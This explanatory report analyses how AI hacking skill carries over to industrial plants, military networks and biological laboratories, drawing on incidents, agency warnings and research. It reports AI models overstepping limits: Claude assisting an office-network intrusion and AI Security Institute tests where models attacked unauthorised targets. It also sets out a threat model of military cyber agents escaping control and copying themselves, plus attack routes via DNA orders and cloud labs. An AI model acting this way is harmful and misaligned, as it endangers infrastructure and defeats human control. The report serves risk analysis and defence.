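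Help Net Security argues from this episode that a model able to identify an industrial gateway and explain its importance supplies the knowledge whose scarcity has limited attacks on plants. But recognising a gateway, whose purpose is explained in its manual, is a different skill from knowing how to flood a compressor, because the effect of moving a valve depends on the rest of the plant. Dragos' own conclusion, which is narrower and better supported, is that current models have not given attackers new abilities specific to industrial systems, but have made those systems more visible to intruders already in the office network.

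That visibility still matters. The Monterrey attacker had shown no earlier interest in OT and no real knowledge of it. Claude identified the gateway within hours of gaining access to the office network, which Dragos says usually takes people considerably longer. It also wrote a 17,000-line program for moving through the network and fixed the program's failures during the intrusion. Many criminals who break in to steal data may have been close to industrial systems without noticing, and a model that points these out could turn some thefts into attempts at sabotage or extortion. Dragos recommends that operators monitor their OT as well as trying to keep intruders out, which may be right, though Dragos has a commercial interest in the advice because it sells monitoring products.

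In August 2026, the National Security Agency and four other agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers are using AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools against Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers look for controllers that are open to the internet and have known flaws or weak passwords. Their targets include controllers built for safety systems.

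The agencies believe that the attackers are studying facilities and testing methods to prepare for disruption. They report no disruption so far and do not name the attackers. They say AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts for industrial systems, but they give no figures and do not explain how they know that AI wrote these scripts. The claim is plausible, since the scripts combine public code with public information about known flaws. Someone using a script that can write to a controller's memory must still decide what to write.

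### Where attacks get stuck

Many small utilities are no longer very hard to break into, with or without AI. On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit the operational technology (OT) of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The treatment plant in Braham went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until the plant restarted. Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, so staff ran them by hand. Lyngaas reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026) that some utilities elsewhere told customers to boil their water. The security company Securin, whose findings TechRadar summarised in November, counted similar incidents in at least 12 states and said the attackers had not needed a conventional software flaw.

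None of these accounts mentions AI. American authorities have investigated a possible Iranian role, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). In Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026), researchers at Tenable, another security company, explain that small utilities keep falling victim because they rarely have OT security staff, their budgets are tight, and some run their equipment through consumer remote-access tools or leave controllers open to the internet. In mid-November, Securin could still reach 791 controllers of one Rockwell model online.

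Skill at writing exploits adds little against a controller with no password. AI could still help an attacker take on more of these utilities at once, or understand what each controller does. The cybersecurity company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices in three months of 2025, spread over 14,426 internet addresses. All the attempts to change data came from one machine. Evidently, many people are looking at these devices but very few of them are tampering with them. Some of those who only look may not want to do harm, and others may not know how.

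Attackers in that second group are limited mainly by their knowledge of the physical process, and that limit may be weakening. Textbooks and manuals explain why liquid ruins a compressor, so a language model can probably explain it too. The details of a particular site are in its project files, which Iran-linked attackers already steal. An attacker who gave those files to a capable model might get a usable explanation of what each valve does. No published test has measured how well this works, and such a test would be more useful than another one on an office network. If it works, a small water system's remaining protection would be staff who can run the equipment by hand and the equipment's own physical limits.

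Large power companies, refineries and chemical plants are harder to damage if they have actually separated their networks and have people monitoring them. An attacker must get into the operational technology (OT) network unnoticed, work out how a complicated process runs without practicing on it, and often defeat a safety system too. Progress on exploits mostly helps with getting into the OT network. Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion between two recent OpenAI models, so attackers may also continue to be caught before they get there. Causing lasting physical damage to these operators probably still requires expert staff and a lot of time, which today mostly only states have.

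These obstacles do little to protect operators that cannot run without their office systems. A pipeline company may have excellent safety valves and still stop deliveries because it can't tell what it has shipped or whether an intruder is about to reach the controls. Its safety depends mainly on defending an ordinary company network, the kind of target AI models have improved fastest at attacking. The attack on Colonial Pipeline needed only a leaked password, and a model that can also find and exploit flaws would give the next attacker more ways in.

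## Military networks: isolation, old equipment and escalation

Armed forces isolate their most sensitive computers far more strictly than water companies do, but they keep equipment in service for decades. How well hacking skill transfers to military networks depends on the target, which can be the office system of an armed force or its contractor, a separate network that carries secrets, the computers inside a weapon, or the command-and-control system that commanders use to follow events and give orders.

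### Offices, contractors and the cloud

Most military computers do the same work as any large employer's, run commercial operating systems and databases, and connect to the internet. An intruder can get in the way the freight company's intruder did, through an exposed server, a stolen password or a deceptive email. Contractors keep weapon designs and maintenance records on similar networks, so a spy may not need to break into a military computer to steal them. Direct transfer of hacking ability is most plausible here because the software is largely the same as on civilian networks.

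Unclassified networks can matter in a war. In the autumn of 2026, people upgrading Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, discovered that hackers had broken in. Cloud One combines commercial clouds from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. It hosts a system that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations, according to Global News' *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*, which carries Reuters' reporting. One source said the hackers had exploited a software flaw to reach the platform's central controls. In theory, they could have used these controls to check which aircraft were ready to fly.

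Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they took anything, and there is no public evidence that AI played a part. A source told the Associated Press that the breach did not affect classified systems, according to Inquisitr's *Hackers breach Air Force's Cloud One, sources tell Reuters* (2026). In response, the Air Force blocked updates to applications on the platform, so its staff could not install fixes just as software makers were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws.

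### Networks that carry secrets

Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet. This stops an attacker who scans the internet for weak machines. It also keeps malicious software from receiving instructions and sending out stolen files in the usual way. That is a particular problem for an AI agent, because the leading language models run in large data centres. To use an agent inside an isolated network, an attacker would have to bring in a model small enough to run on the computers there, or hijack one the network's owner had already installed.

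People can still carry malicious software into an isolated network. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malicious software, later known as Agent.btz, spread through unclassified and classified networks of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, made the incident public in 2010 and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The Pentagon banned removable drives for more than a year, and the clean-up reportedly took about fourteen months.

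The gap may still have limited the damage. The software on the classified side tried to contact its controllers, which helped analysts discover it. No public account shows that classified files got out. A program that only destroys data does not need to send anything back, so isolation gives less protection against sabotage than against theft.

Isolated networks also run software that other networks use. In October 2026, US agencies told organisations to urgently patch two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The following month, the National Security Agency's internal classified network went down because some systems failed to restart after the patching, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Someone already inside that network might have been able to exploit the PHP flaws, though an attacker on the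 internet could not have done so directly.

The disruption continued for three days. Officials insisted that it was not a cyberattack, and *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) cites sources who said intelligence operations had continued. Reports differ on whether AI helped find the original flaws. CBS News says it did, while *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that nobody yet knew whether AI or people had found them. Either way, faster discovery of flaws creates pressure to repair old equipment faster than can be done safely.

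Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos Preview "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command. An unnamed official gave a more modest account in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

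The two accounts can't both be right about what the model did in those hours. The official's version is safer to rely on because the official claims less, but the official is anonymous and the NSA declined to comment. Nobody has published the conditions of the test. The agencies took part, so they probably gave the model access to the systems or to copies of them. If so, the test is evidence about flaws inside classified networks, but not about whether a model could get in from outside.

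Other models may be able to find the same flaws. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. They were asking the government to lift restrictions on those models, so they had a reason to play down the difference between Mythos and other models. The NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos because of the same dispute between Anthropic and the government, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

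### Computers inside weapons

A modern aircraft or warship contains many computers that exchange data over specialised internal links. An intruder might reach them through a maintenance laptop, a software update, a radio link, or a component supplier. Ground stations and ships' consoles may run commercial operating systems and open-source programs, while flight controls are more likely to use custom software. Isolating these computers from the internet keeps a stranger from exploring them online, but does not protect them from a tampered update delivered by a supplier.

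Much of the public evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. In October 2018 the GAO reported that from 2012 to 2017 Pentagon testers routinely found flaws that could endanger the mission in nearly all the weapon systems they tested during development. In one case, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. On one programme, engineers had corrected only one of twenty flaws from an earlier assessment. Some officials dismissed such results as unrealistic.

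In a follow-up report in March 2021, the GAO found that weapon programmes had gained better access to security experts and were testing more, but three of the five contracts it examined had contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. Contractors have little reason to build in protections that the contract doesn't require, and adding them to a finished weapon costs more. The Pentagon keeps the details of particular weapons secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of the old flaws remain.

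The GAO's findings undermine the idea that weapons are safe because they are obscure. They are weaker evidence of what AI would add, because the testers succeeded with fairly simple tools, and an attacker who can guess a password in nine seconds doesn't need a better exploit. A real enemy usually lacks the testers' access to the weapon. An AI model could help an enemy gain that access by breaking into the supplier that writes the updates, since a supplier's office network is ordinary IT. The attacker would then need to alter the update so that it passed the buyer's checks and caused a failure at a useful moment, which requires knowledge of the weapon that few people outside the programme have.

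No one has published a test of a leading AI model against a weapon system. Models have found flaws in browsers and operating systems, which gives some reason to expect that they would find flaws in a weapon's software if someone supplied the code.

### Command and control

Command and control is the most mixed of the four targets because it includes dedicated radars, satellites and classified networks but also depends on commercial services. One application on Cloud One, for instance, combines air-defence radar data from across North America. An attacker who can't enter an isolated command centre may be able to interfere with the data it receives or the orders it sends.

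On 24 February 2022, about an hour before invading Ukraine, Russia attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat, whose users included Ukrainian forces. The intruders entered through a misconfigured remote-access device on the ground and moved to the part of the network that manages customers' modems. From there they sent commands that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working, which also disrupted remote monitoring of German wind turbines. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May.

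The intruders could reach every modem at once through the controls of one commercial supplier, without having to approach a satellite or enter a Ukrainian military network. Separating Ukrainian command posts from the internet would not have prevented the attack, because the posts still needed a link to the units they commanded.

It is less certain how much the attack helped Russia. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later said that satellite links had been a backup and that the military relied mainly on landlines. If so, the attack succeeded technically but did not silence the army, which could still communicate by landline. A force with no alternative to satellite links would have suffered much more.

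### State programmes and commercial models

Governments are building their own hacking agents. The US Army's cyber command began developing agents in April 2026 for jobs such as analysing possible exploits, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command has since mapped out a full defensive team of agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that it was using these abilities to run, defend and attack networks. A person oversees all the work for now, but the command intends to let the agents do more alone as they prove reliable.

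Misuse of commercial models differs because the developer hasn't agreed to it and can close the account. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) recounts Microsoft's 2024 report that Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence unit, had used language models to research satellite communication protocols and radar imaging. These subjects were relevant to Ukrainian military equipment, but reading about a protocol falls far short of breaking into a satellite. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 went much further and targeted government agencies, among others, though Anthropic did not report a break-in to a military system.

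Volunteers could also misuse these models. Within weeks of Russia's invasion, a channel that coordinated volunteer hackers for Ukraine had about 300,000 subscribers. They mostly flooded Russian websites with traffic, and Saito and colleagues note that they persistently chose banks, pharmacies and other civilian targets. Capable agents would let such volunteers attempt intrusions without a government choosing the target or knowing about it.

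No public account describes a commercial AI model breaking into a classified network during a real attack, taking control of a weapon, or reaching the systems that command nuclear forces. This is weak evidence that none of these things has happened, because a successful attacker would keep quiet and a military that discovered the intrusion would usually have reasons to do the same.

### An agent that nobody can recall

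The attackers discussed so far want a particular result. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) worry more about a weapon that its owner loses control of. They define a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyber operations. They know of no public evidence that anyone has deployed one.

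Dubber and Lazar first argue that states will soon be able to build such agents. They go through a standard seven-stage description of a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to the final objective, and find AI tools that can perform every stage but the last with little human help. They think states mainly still need to combine the tools. Events since 2025 support much of this. Mythos Preview has completed a full network takeover on an undefended range, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them. Dubber and Lazar consider AI tools weakest at the last stage, choosing and achieving the objective, and attacks on physical equipment also tend to stall there.

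Dubber and Lazar also expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilian life is a strong means of coercion. A small power without nuclear weapons might even want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government or cuts it off from the network. They think competition will push states to field such weapons before fully testing them.

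Their third premise distinguishes these agents from armed drones. A drone that escapes control runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software can copy itself. An agent could spread copies across many countries, or split one model into parts that run on different computers and replace any that defenders shut down.

Someone could lose control of such an agent if an operation went wrong or the agent escaped during development. Defenders could then never be sure they had removed every copy, and the agent could keep attacking the infrastructure it was built to attack. Dubber and Lazar call this a path to catastrophe, by which they mean enormous losses from an event whose probability may be low or unknown.

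A shortage of skilled hackers may help explain why the powerful states that already employ them have not caused a catastrophe. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber chief, said in September 2026 that its forces receive far more requests for cyber operations than they can fulfil (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, as Withers does, that cyberattacks have had modest effects in war because of the labour they require. They expect AI to remove this limit, though two of them work for a company that develops hacking agents.

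Staff shortages are only part of the explanation. Bahrami and colleagues cite the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who argues that speed, intensity and control trade off against one another in cyber operations, so a faster attack, for example, tends to be weaker or less predictable. States gain a more useful weapon if AI improves all three. If it improves only speed and intensity, the weapon becomes harder to control, which makes the accident Dubber and Lazar describe more likely but also gives commanders a reason not to use the weapon.

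Persistence is a harder problem for the argument, because a large language model is much harder to copy and hide than a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. NotPetya, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, took up only a few hundred kilobytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, NotPetya could copy itself in less than a tenth of a second, while the model would need about 22 hours. The model would then need powerful processors to run on, and their owner might notice the load.

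Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies without prompt detection. They suggest that an agent could install the full model only on machines with idle processors and put tiny programs elsewhere. That could work for a while, and smaller models will make it easier. But copying files once is less conspicuous than running a model for months. They also admit that splitting a model across distant machines makes it slow and harder to coordinate. An agent could instead use stolen accounts to send its requests to a commercial model, but then the provider could cut it off.

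The risk of harming itself doesn't reliably deter a state from releasing an uncontrolled agent, even though its own banks and power companies use much the same software as its enemies. Western governments attribute the NotPetya attack to Russian military intelligence, which aimed it at Ukraine, but it also hit Russian companies, including the oil company Rosneft. Self-interest gives even less protection against accidents, because nobody decides to cause them.

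However, the idea of automatic retaliation is weaker than it looks, because a secret weapon deters nobody, and a state that reveals which flaws it would exploit invites its enemies to repair them. Dubber and Lazar use this point to explain why arms control is difficult, but they don't apply it to their own premise about deterrence. An agent that can find new flaws itself might avoid the problem, because its owner could advertise the agent without naming a flaw, though enemies would still have to believe that it worked.

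Even a persistent agent would cause a catastrophe only if it did damage faster than people could repair it. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing these two speeds. If an agent disabled twenty systems a day and engineers restored fifteen, the number out of service would grow by five every day. Dubber and Lazar don't estimate either speed, or the chance that a state loses control of an agent. They criticise other writers on AI risk for showing only that a disaster is conceivable. Their own argument goes only a little further, by identifying a weapon that states have reasons to build and a failure that would be hard to reverse.

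### When spying looks like preparation for attack

An intrusion can be dangerous even if it damages nothing. A spy who wants to read messages in an enemy's command system has to enter it, map it and keep a way back in. An attacker who plans to disable the system on the first day of a war does the same things first. A defender who discovers the intruder cannot tell from the access alone whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, and the intruder can often replace a program that copies files with one that deletes them. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) describes this problem.

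Some warning and command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which makes the problem worse. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that a state might mistake an operation against such a system for preparation for a nuclear strike. Suppose that during a crisis one country finds an intruder in the network that carries data from its early-warning satellites. The intruder may only want to learn how the satellites work. But the country's leaders have to consider that they could soon lose warning of an attack, so they may disperse their missiles or let lower-ranking officers launch them. The other country sees the missiles moving, doesn't know why, and raises its own readiness.

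American officials have misjudged an intrusion before. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into unclassified military computers through a known flaw. Officials suspected Iraq, partly because some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates. The intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them. Investigators identified them within weeks, and the mistake did not lead to a strike. The computers were much less sensitive than an early-warning system.

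Governments have spied on one another's computers for decades without a publicly known case of a misread intrusion leading to armed force. They probably expect a good deal of espionage and allow for it. Independent sources of information also help officers recognize false alarms. In 1979, American warning computers displayed a training scenario as a real Soviet missile attack, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and dismissed it within minutes. An intruder who corrupted several of those sources at once would remove this protection.

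AI could make misreading more likely by increasing the number of intrusions and of people who can carry them out. If a volunteer's AI agent reached a military network during a war, it might look like the work of the government the volunteer supports, and that government's truthful denial might not be believed. A state's own AI agents could cause the same confusion if they exceeded their orders. In tests at the AI Security Institute, models attacked targets that nobody had authorised. An espionage agent that did this inside a foreign military's network could enter a warning system its operators had meant to avoid.

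MeriTalk reports that the US Army is paying companies to develop agents that detect malicious activity on its networks and respond without waiting for a person. Isolating an infected computer is fairly harmless, but in a warning system the same response could disconnect a sensor. Officers who lost its data during a crisis might blame the enemy for a failure their own software caused.

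## Biological research: what a break-in can and cannot provide

In biology, a break-in usually leads to harm only if the attacker gets something from it and uses it elsewhere. Controlling a laboratory's database does not by itself make anyone ill, whereas controlling a payment system is enough to stop payments. Most of the danger in biology therefore falls under access through break-in.

The field that studies these dangers is called *cyberbiosecurity*. *Evaluating laboratory cyberbiosecurity capacity in Morocco* explains that it deals with risks that neither computer security nor biosecurity adequately covers alone. An intruder at a biological organisation could steal confidential data, falsify results, tamper with orders for synthetic DNA, or take control of laboratory equipment. Some of these actions would bring the intruder much closer than others to causing serious biological harm, such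 as an outbreak.

### Stolen data

Real intrusions usually result in theft. In June 2026 a criminal group called FulcrumSec claimed to have taken 1.3 terabytes of data from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, including clinical trial records, research documents and dozens of AI models. Republic World's *Ozempic Maker Novo Nordisk Hit by Massive Cyberattack* reports that the group demanded $25 million and then began publishing samples. The group said it got in using login details left exposed in the company's development systems. Novo Nordisk confirmed an intrusion but not its scale, and its main platforms kept running. *Novo Nordisk reveals clinical trials data breached in cyberattack* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the trial data was pseudonymous and apparently could not be linked to actual people.

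A month later the American drug maker Amgen disclosed that hackers had stolen company data and patients' health information from cloud storage run by outside providers. Amgen had found no effect on its products or manufacturing, according to CNA's *Amgen discloses data breach involving patient health information*. Pharmaphorum's *Roche hit by cyberattack, with hackers seeking ransom* (2026) reported that in December the Swiss company Roche confirmed an attack by hackers who claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of its data. None of these accounts says that the attackers used AI.

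These thefts harmed patients' privacy and the companies' businesses, but they probably brought nobody closer to a biological weapon. Research on an obesity drug is valuable to a competitor or a blackmailer but almost useless for starting an outbreak.

Other biological data is more sensitive. According to the Moroccan study, laboratory databases record which dangerous organisms a laboratory holds, where it keeps them, and how it transports them. A thief could use this information to choose a target, but would still have to get past locks and staff, then keep the organism alive and grow it. Unpublished research on dangerous organisms might save an expert some time, but it would help a beginner much less.

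Attackers may also be targeting the people who write biology software. *Five Things*, from the newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), relays a Socket Security report of 23 malicious software packages designed to steal these developers' passwords and cloud credentials, though the newsletter's writer says he is not qualified to check the report. If the report is right, the credentials could matter more than any one file, because some might also open accounts that control equipment or place orders.

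### False results

In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington used a strand of DNA to take over a computer (Ney, Koscher and colleagues, *Computer Security, Privacy, and DNA Sequencing*). A sequencing machine reads the order of the chemical units in a DNA sample and records it as a string of letters, which programs then process. The researchers designed a strand whose letters became malicious instructions when a program converted them. They had a company make the strand, sequenced it, and gained remote control of the computer that processed the resulting file.

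The researchers had made this much easier than a real attack would be by putting the flaw into the program themselves and turning off standard protections. Any reading error or backwards reading of the strand would break the exploit, so only about 37% of the readings contained working instructions. The strand had no biological function and endangered only the computer. The University of Washington's *Computer Security and Privacy in DNA Sequencing* stressed that there was no cause for alarm and no known attack on such software.

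Ney and colleagues' survey of real programs is more relevant to AI hacking. They examined 13 widely used open-source programs for analysing DNA and found that these used unsafe functions much more often than software that attackers regularly target, such as web servers. They also easily found three memory errors that made programs crash. AI models are now good at finding this type of error, and an attacker wouldn't need to order any DNA to exploit one.

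Users had nothing to repair after the demonstration, because the flaw existed only in the researchers' copy of the program. The wider problem has no single fix, because many separate groups maintain biology software. This makes the software hard to patch and leaves outdated versions in use. Makers of sequencing machines have since repaired some flaws. In April 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that an intruder could remotely take over several models made by Illumina, the largest manufacturer, and alter their results. Illumina issued a patch, and neither organisation knew of an attack.

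False results could mislead doctors or waste years of research. Researchers at a 2026 IEEE workshop on cyberbiosecurity described how accidental errors, such as assigning a sequence to the wrong species, pass unnoticed from one biological database to another. Deliberate errors might spread the same way, but none of this creates a dangerous organism.

A break-in could still make an existing outbreak worse. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, told the World Economic Forum (2025) that databases for tracking disease and factories for vaccines and treatments are often connected to the internet but have little protection against hacking. An attacker who corrupted the data or stopped a factory during an epidemic would delay the response.

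Drug makers have already suffered such delays. In 2017 the NotPetya worm disrupted research and manufacturing at the American company Merck, which had to borrow doses of a vaccine from a government stockpile. In August 2026 a cyberattack disrupted the worldwide operations of Boston Scientific, a medical device maker, according to pharmaphorum's *Cyberattack on Boston Scientific causes global ops disruption* (2026). Such an attack is direct transfer, because it stops an organisation by stopping its computers, and AI hacking skill helps with it about as much as with an attack on any other manufacturer. It would cause serious biological harm only if it coincided with an outbreak.

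### Orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often design a DNA sequence on a computer and order it from a company, which usually checks the order first.

Rami Puzis and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel described an attack on this chain in *Increased cyber-biosecurity for DNA synthesis* (2020), a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*. Malicious software on a biologist's computer could change part of an order, so that the biologist unknowingly received DNA with a harmful function. The researchers also tested whether checks that followed US government guidance would catch disguised harmful sequences. The checks missed 16 of 50, according to Ben-Gurion University (2020).

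The university called this an end-to-end attack, but a failed check is still several steps from an injury. The attacker would have to know what the biologist was working on and which procedures would follow, and the biologist would have to carry on without noticing that the DNA was wrong. Dark Reading's *As DNA Synthesis Evolves, Cyber-Physical Attack Worries Grow* notes that such attacks generally require a lot of detailed knowledge. If everything worked, the dangerous material would be in the victim's laboratory, where it would threaten the staff first, and the attacker would still have none of it.

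AI hacking skill would help with only part of this attack. Criminals have long used malware to alter what people send through a web browser, for example to redirect bank transfers. Choosing the change and predicting what the biologist will do with the result are harder, and both require knowledge of biology.

Puzis and colleagues proposed a better method of checking orders, and in 2023 the US government replaced the guidance they had tested. The figure of 16 in 50 therefore applies to the old guidance and doesn't show how many of the same samples would get through now. Better checks make tampering with an order less useful, but they leave the biologist's computer as vulnerable as before.

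The demonstration weakened the common assumption that an attacker has to handle dangerous material personally. In the attack that Puzis and colleagues described, a trained biologist unwittingly supplies the equipment and the skill.

### Materials, equipment and practice

The main reason to doubt that hacking leads to biological harm is that stolen information does not come with the means to use it. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* (Smith, Hanke and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Johns Hopkins University, names three traditional obstacles to misuse: getting the materials, carrying out complicated procedures, and acquiring *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. For example, an experienced biologist may notice from the look of some cells that a culture is going wrong, and a thief doesn't gain this ability by copying the laboratory's files.

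Some researchers think this obstacle is smaller than it seems. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that AI models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Harvard's Belfer Center takes a middle position, that physical bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening". But if Brent and McKelvey are right, an attacker can get the missing knowledge by asking a model, which requires no break-in. Their argument therefore supports correlated capability more than it supports access through break-in.

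The objection also doesn't apply to laboratories that already hold dangerous organisms. These laboratories keep the air pressure lower inside than outside so that air doesn't leak out. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* lists the networked systems that control this pressure among the weak points that governments should address. An intruder who disturbed these systems would need no biological skill, because the organism is already there. But the laboratories also use sealed cabinets, filters and protective clothing, which don't all depend on the same computers, so losing control of the pressure would not by itself release anything.

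### Laboratories that run on software

The objection is hardest to defend for laboratories where machines do the physical work. In a *cloud laboratory*, customers design an experiment and send it over the internet, and robots and staff carry it out. Smith and colleagues cite a RAND survey that found 15 organisations in five countries running such laboratories. An intruder who took one over would have equipment and basic materials, and might not need much practical skill.

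OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI model GPT-5 directed a cloud laboratory belonging to the American company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply, using machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, the laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the cost to 40% below the best earlier result.

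People still had to handle the ingredients and improve the procedures. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against giving the AI all the credit. The work involved one harmless protein and one well-studied process, and software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The experiment shows that a model can direct thousands of variations on a routine experiment, which is much easier than getting a laboratory to do something complicated for the first time.

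Smith and colleagues use the term *latent capability* for what a laboratory could produce if an attacker took it over. This may be very different from what the laboratory normally handles. A laboratory that works only with harmless organisms might have equipment that could also make dangerous ones. US biosafety rules can fail to cover this capability because they mostly depend on what a laboratory knowingly handles.

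Between September and December 2025, the researchers interviewed 21 people, including laboratory operators and biosecurity experts. Most of the operators and experts did not believe that today's automated laboratories could produce dangerous organisms without extensive work by on-site staff. Many cloud laboratories mainly do routine analysis, and setting up a new procedure takes considerable effort even for legitimate customers. Staff would also probably notice an unfamiliar type of experiment. The interviews suggest that cloud laboratories still depend heavily on people, although SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes them as "fully automated".

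This reassuring assessment is expert opinion. Smith and colleagues say nobody has tested what these laboratories could make, and they recommend that any test use harmless substitutes. They add that some laboratories outside their review may be more capable.

For an attacker to succeed, the laboratory must be capable of the work, the attacker must get control of it, and the attacker must have instructions that suit its machines. AI hacking skill helps with the second condition, so it adds little danger while laboratories can do little without their staff, and would add much more if they could do more. In an invented example, if an attacker has a 10% chance of taking control and the laboratory then has a 1% chance of being able to do the work without staff, the combined chance is 0.1%. Better hacking that raises the 10% to 90% makes it 0.9%. If automation also raises the 1% to 50%, the combined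 chance becomes 45%. These figures don't account for the need for suitable instructions or the difficulty of getting the product out of the building.

Current defences are uneven. Some of the people Smith and colleagues interviewed said that certain cloud laboratories have strong computer security. Others said that laboratory equipment has known flaws and that even well-funded facilities may never have let outsiders test whether their isolated networks are really isolated. Smith and colleagues think only highly capable attackers could take full control of a laboratory today, but they expect this to change as hacking tools improve. A break-in would also spare an attacker the high cost of buying enough laboratory time for a dangerous project.

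*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* proposes that cloud laboratories review experiments when customers submit them. This could stop a suspicious customer, but an intruder who had reached the software behind the review might bypass it. A similar problem arises when AI agents run the equipment. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) built an agent that operated a chemical analysis instrument within set limits and deferred to a person when it reached them. Such limits would restrain an intruder who hijacked the agent only if the intruder could not also change them.

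Contract laboratories, where staff do experiments for paying customers, pose a similar risk even without robots. An intruder who forged an order from a trusted customer could use the laboratory's skilled staff as well as its equipment. But the staff can ask why a regular customer suddenly wants something unusual, and they can refuse. Automated laboratories are meant to need fewer such people, so Smith and colleagues doubt that human oversight will keep up as the laboratories grow.

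Automated laboratories can also cause harm without making a weapon. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a wrong command from a language model could damage equipment or create a hazard. Smith and colleagues give the example of a unit error that makes a laboratory produce far more of a toxic substance than intended. An intruder could cause such an accident on purpose, and the likely victims would be the people in the building. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, note that people are less likely to step in when the laboratory is far away and hard to observe.

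## Does skill at hacking predict skill at biology?

An attacker who can get the missing knowledge from an AI model does not need to steal it from a laboratory. Amodei's warning that biological risks may soon follow cyber risks is about this danger, as is SecureBio's forecast of a "Bio Mythos" moment. Amodei and SecureBio both assume correlated capability, the claim that the progress that made models good at hacking is also making them good at dangerous biology. Part of this claim can be checked, because testers have scored many of the same models in both fields.

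### What the two fields share

Much of the computer work in hacking and biology is similar. A biologist planning an experiment reads long technical documents, keeps track of dozens of steps, notices a result that doesn't fit, and works out why. A model looking for a software flaw does much the same with code. A model that reasons better and stays on course through long tasks should therefore do better at both.

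Skill at hacking and skill at biology overlap partly because both can involve programming. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on computer-based tasks that used to require experienced biologists, such as writing code that makes a laboratory robot carry out a standard procedure. When SecureBio ran a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on these tasks, the model reasoned well about the biology but sometimes made elementary mistakes, such as wrong indentation in a script. It could have scored higher by programming more carefully, without knowing more biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) also reports that AI coding agents have lowered the barriers to computational biology.

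People who believe that AI skill at hacking and skill at biology are correlated can cite GPT-5.5. It beat the AI Security Institute's trend for hacking and outscored every human expert who took SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that focus on troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

### SecureBio's index

SecureBio supports its forecast with a chart of models' cyber and biological capabilities, and with the steady rise of its Bio Capabilities Index. The index combines a model's results on several biology tests into one number. SecureBio took the method from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines 41 tests of many kinds.

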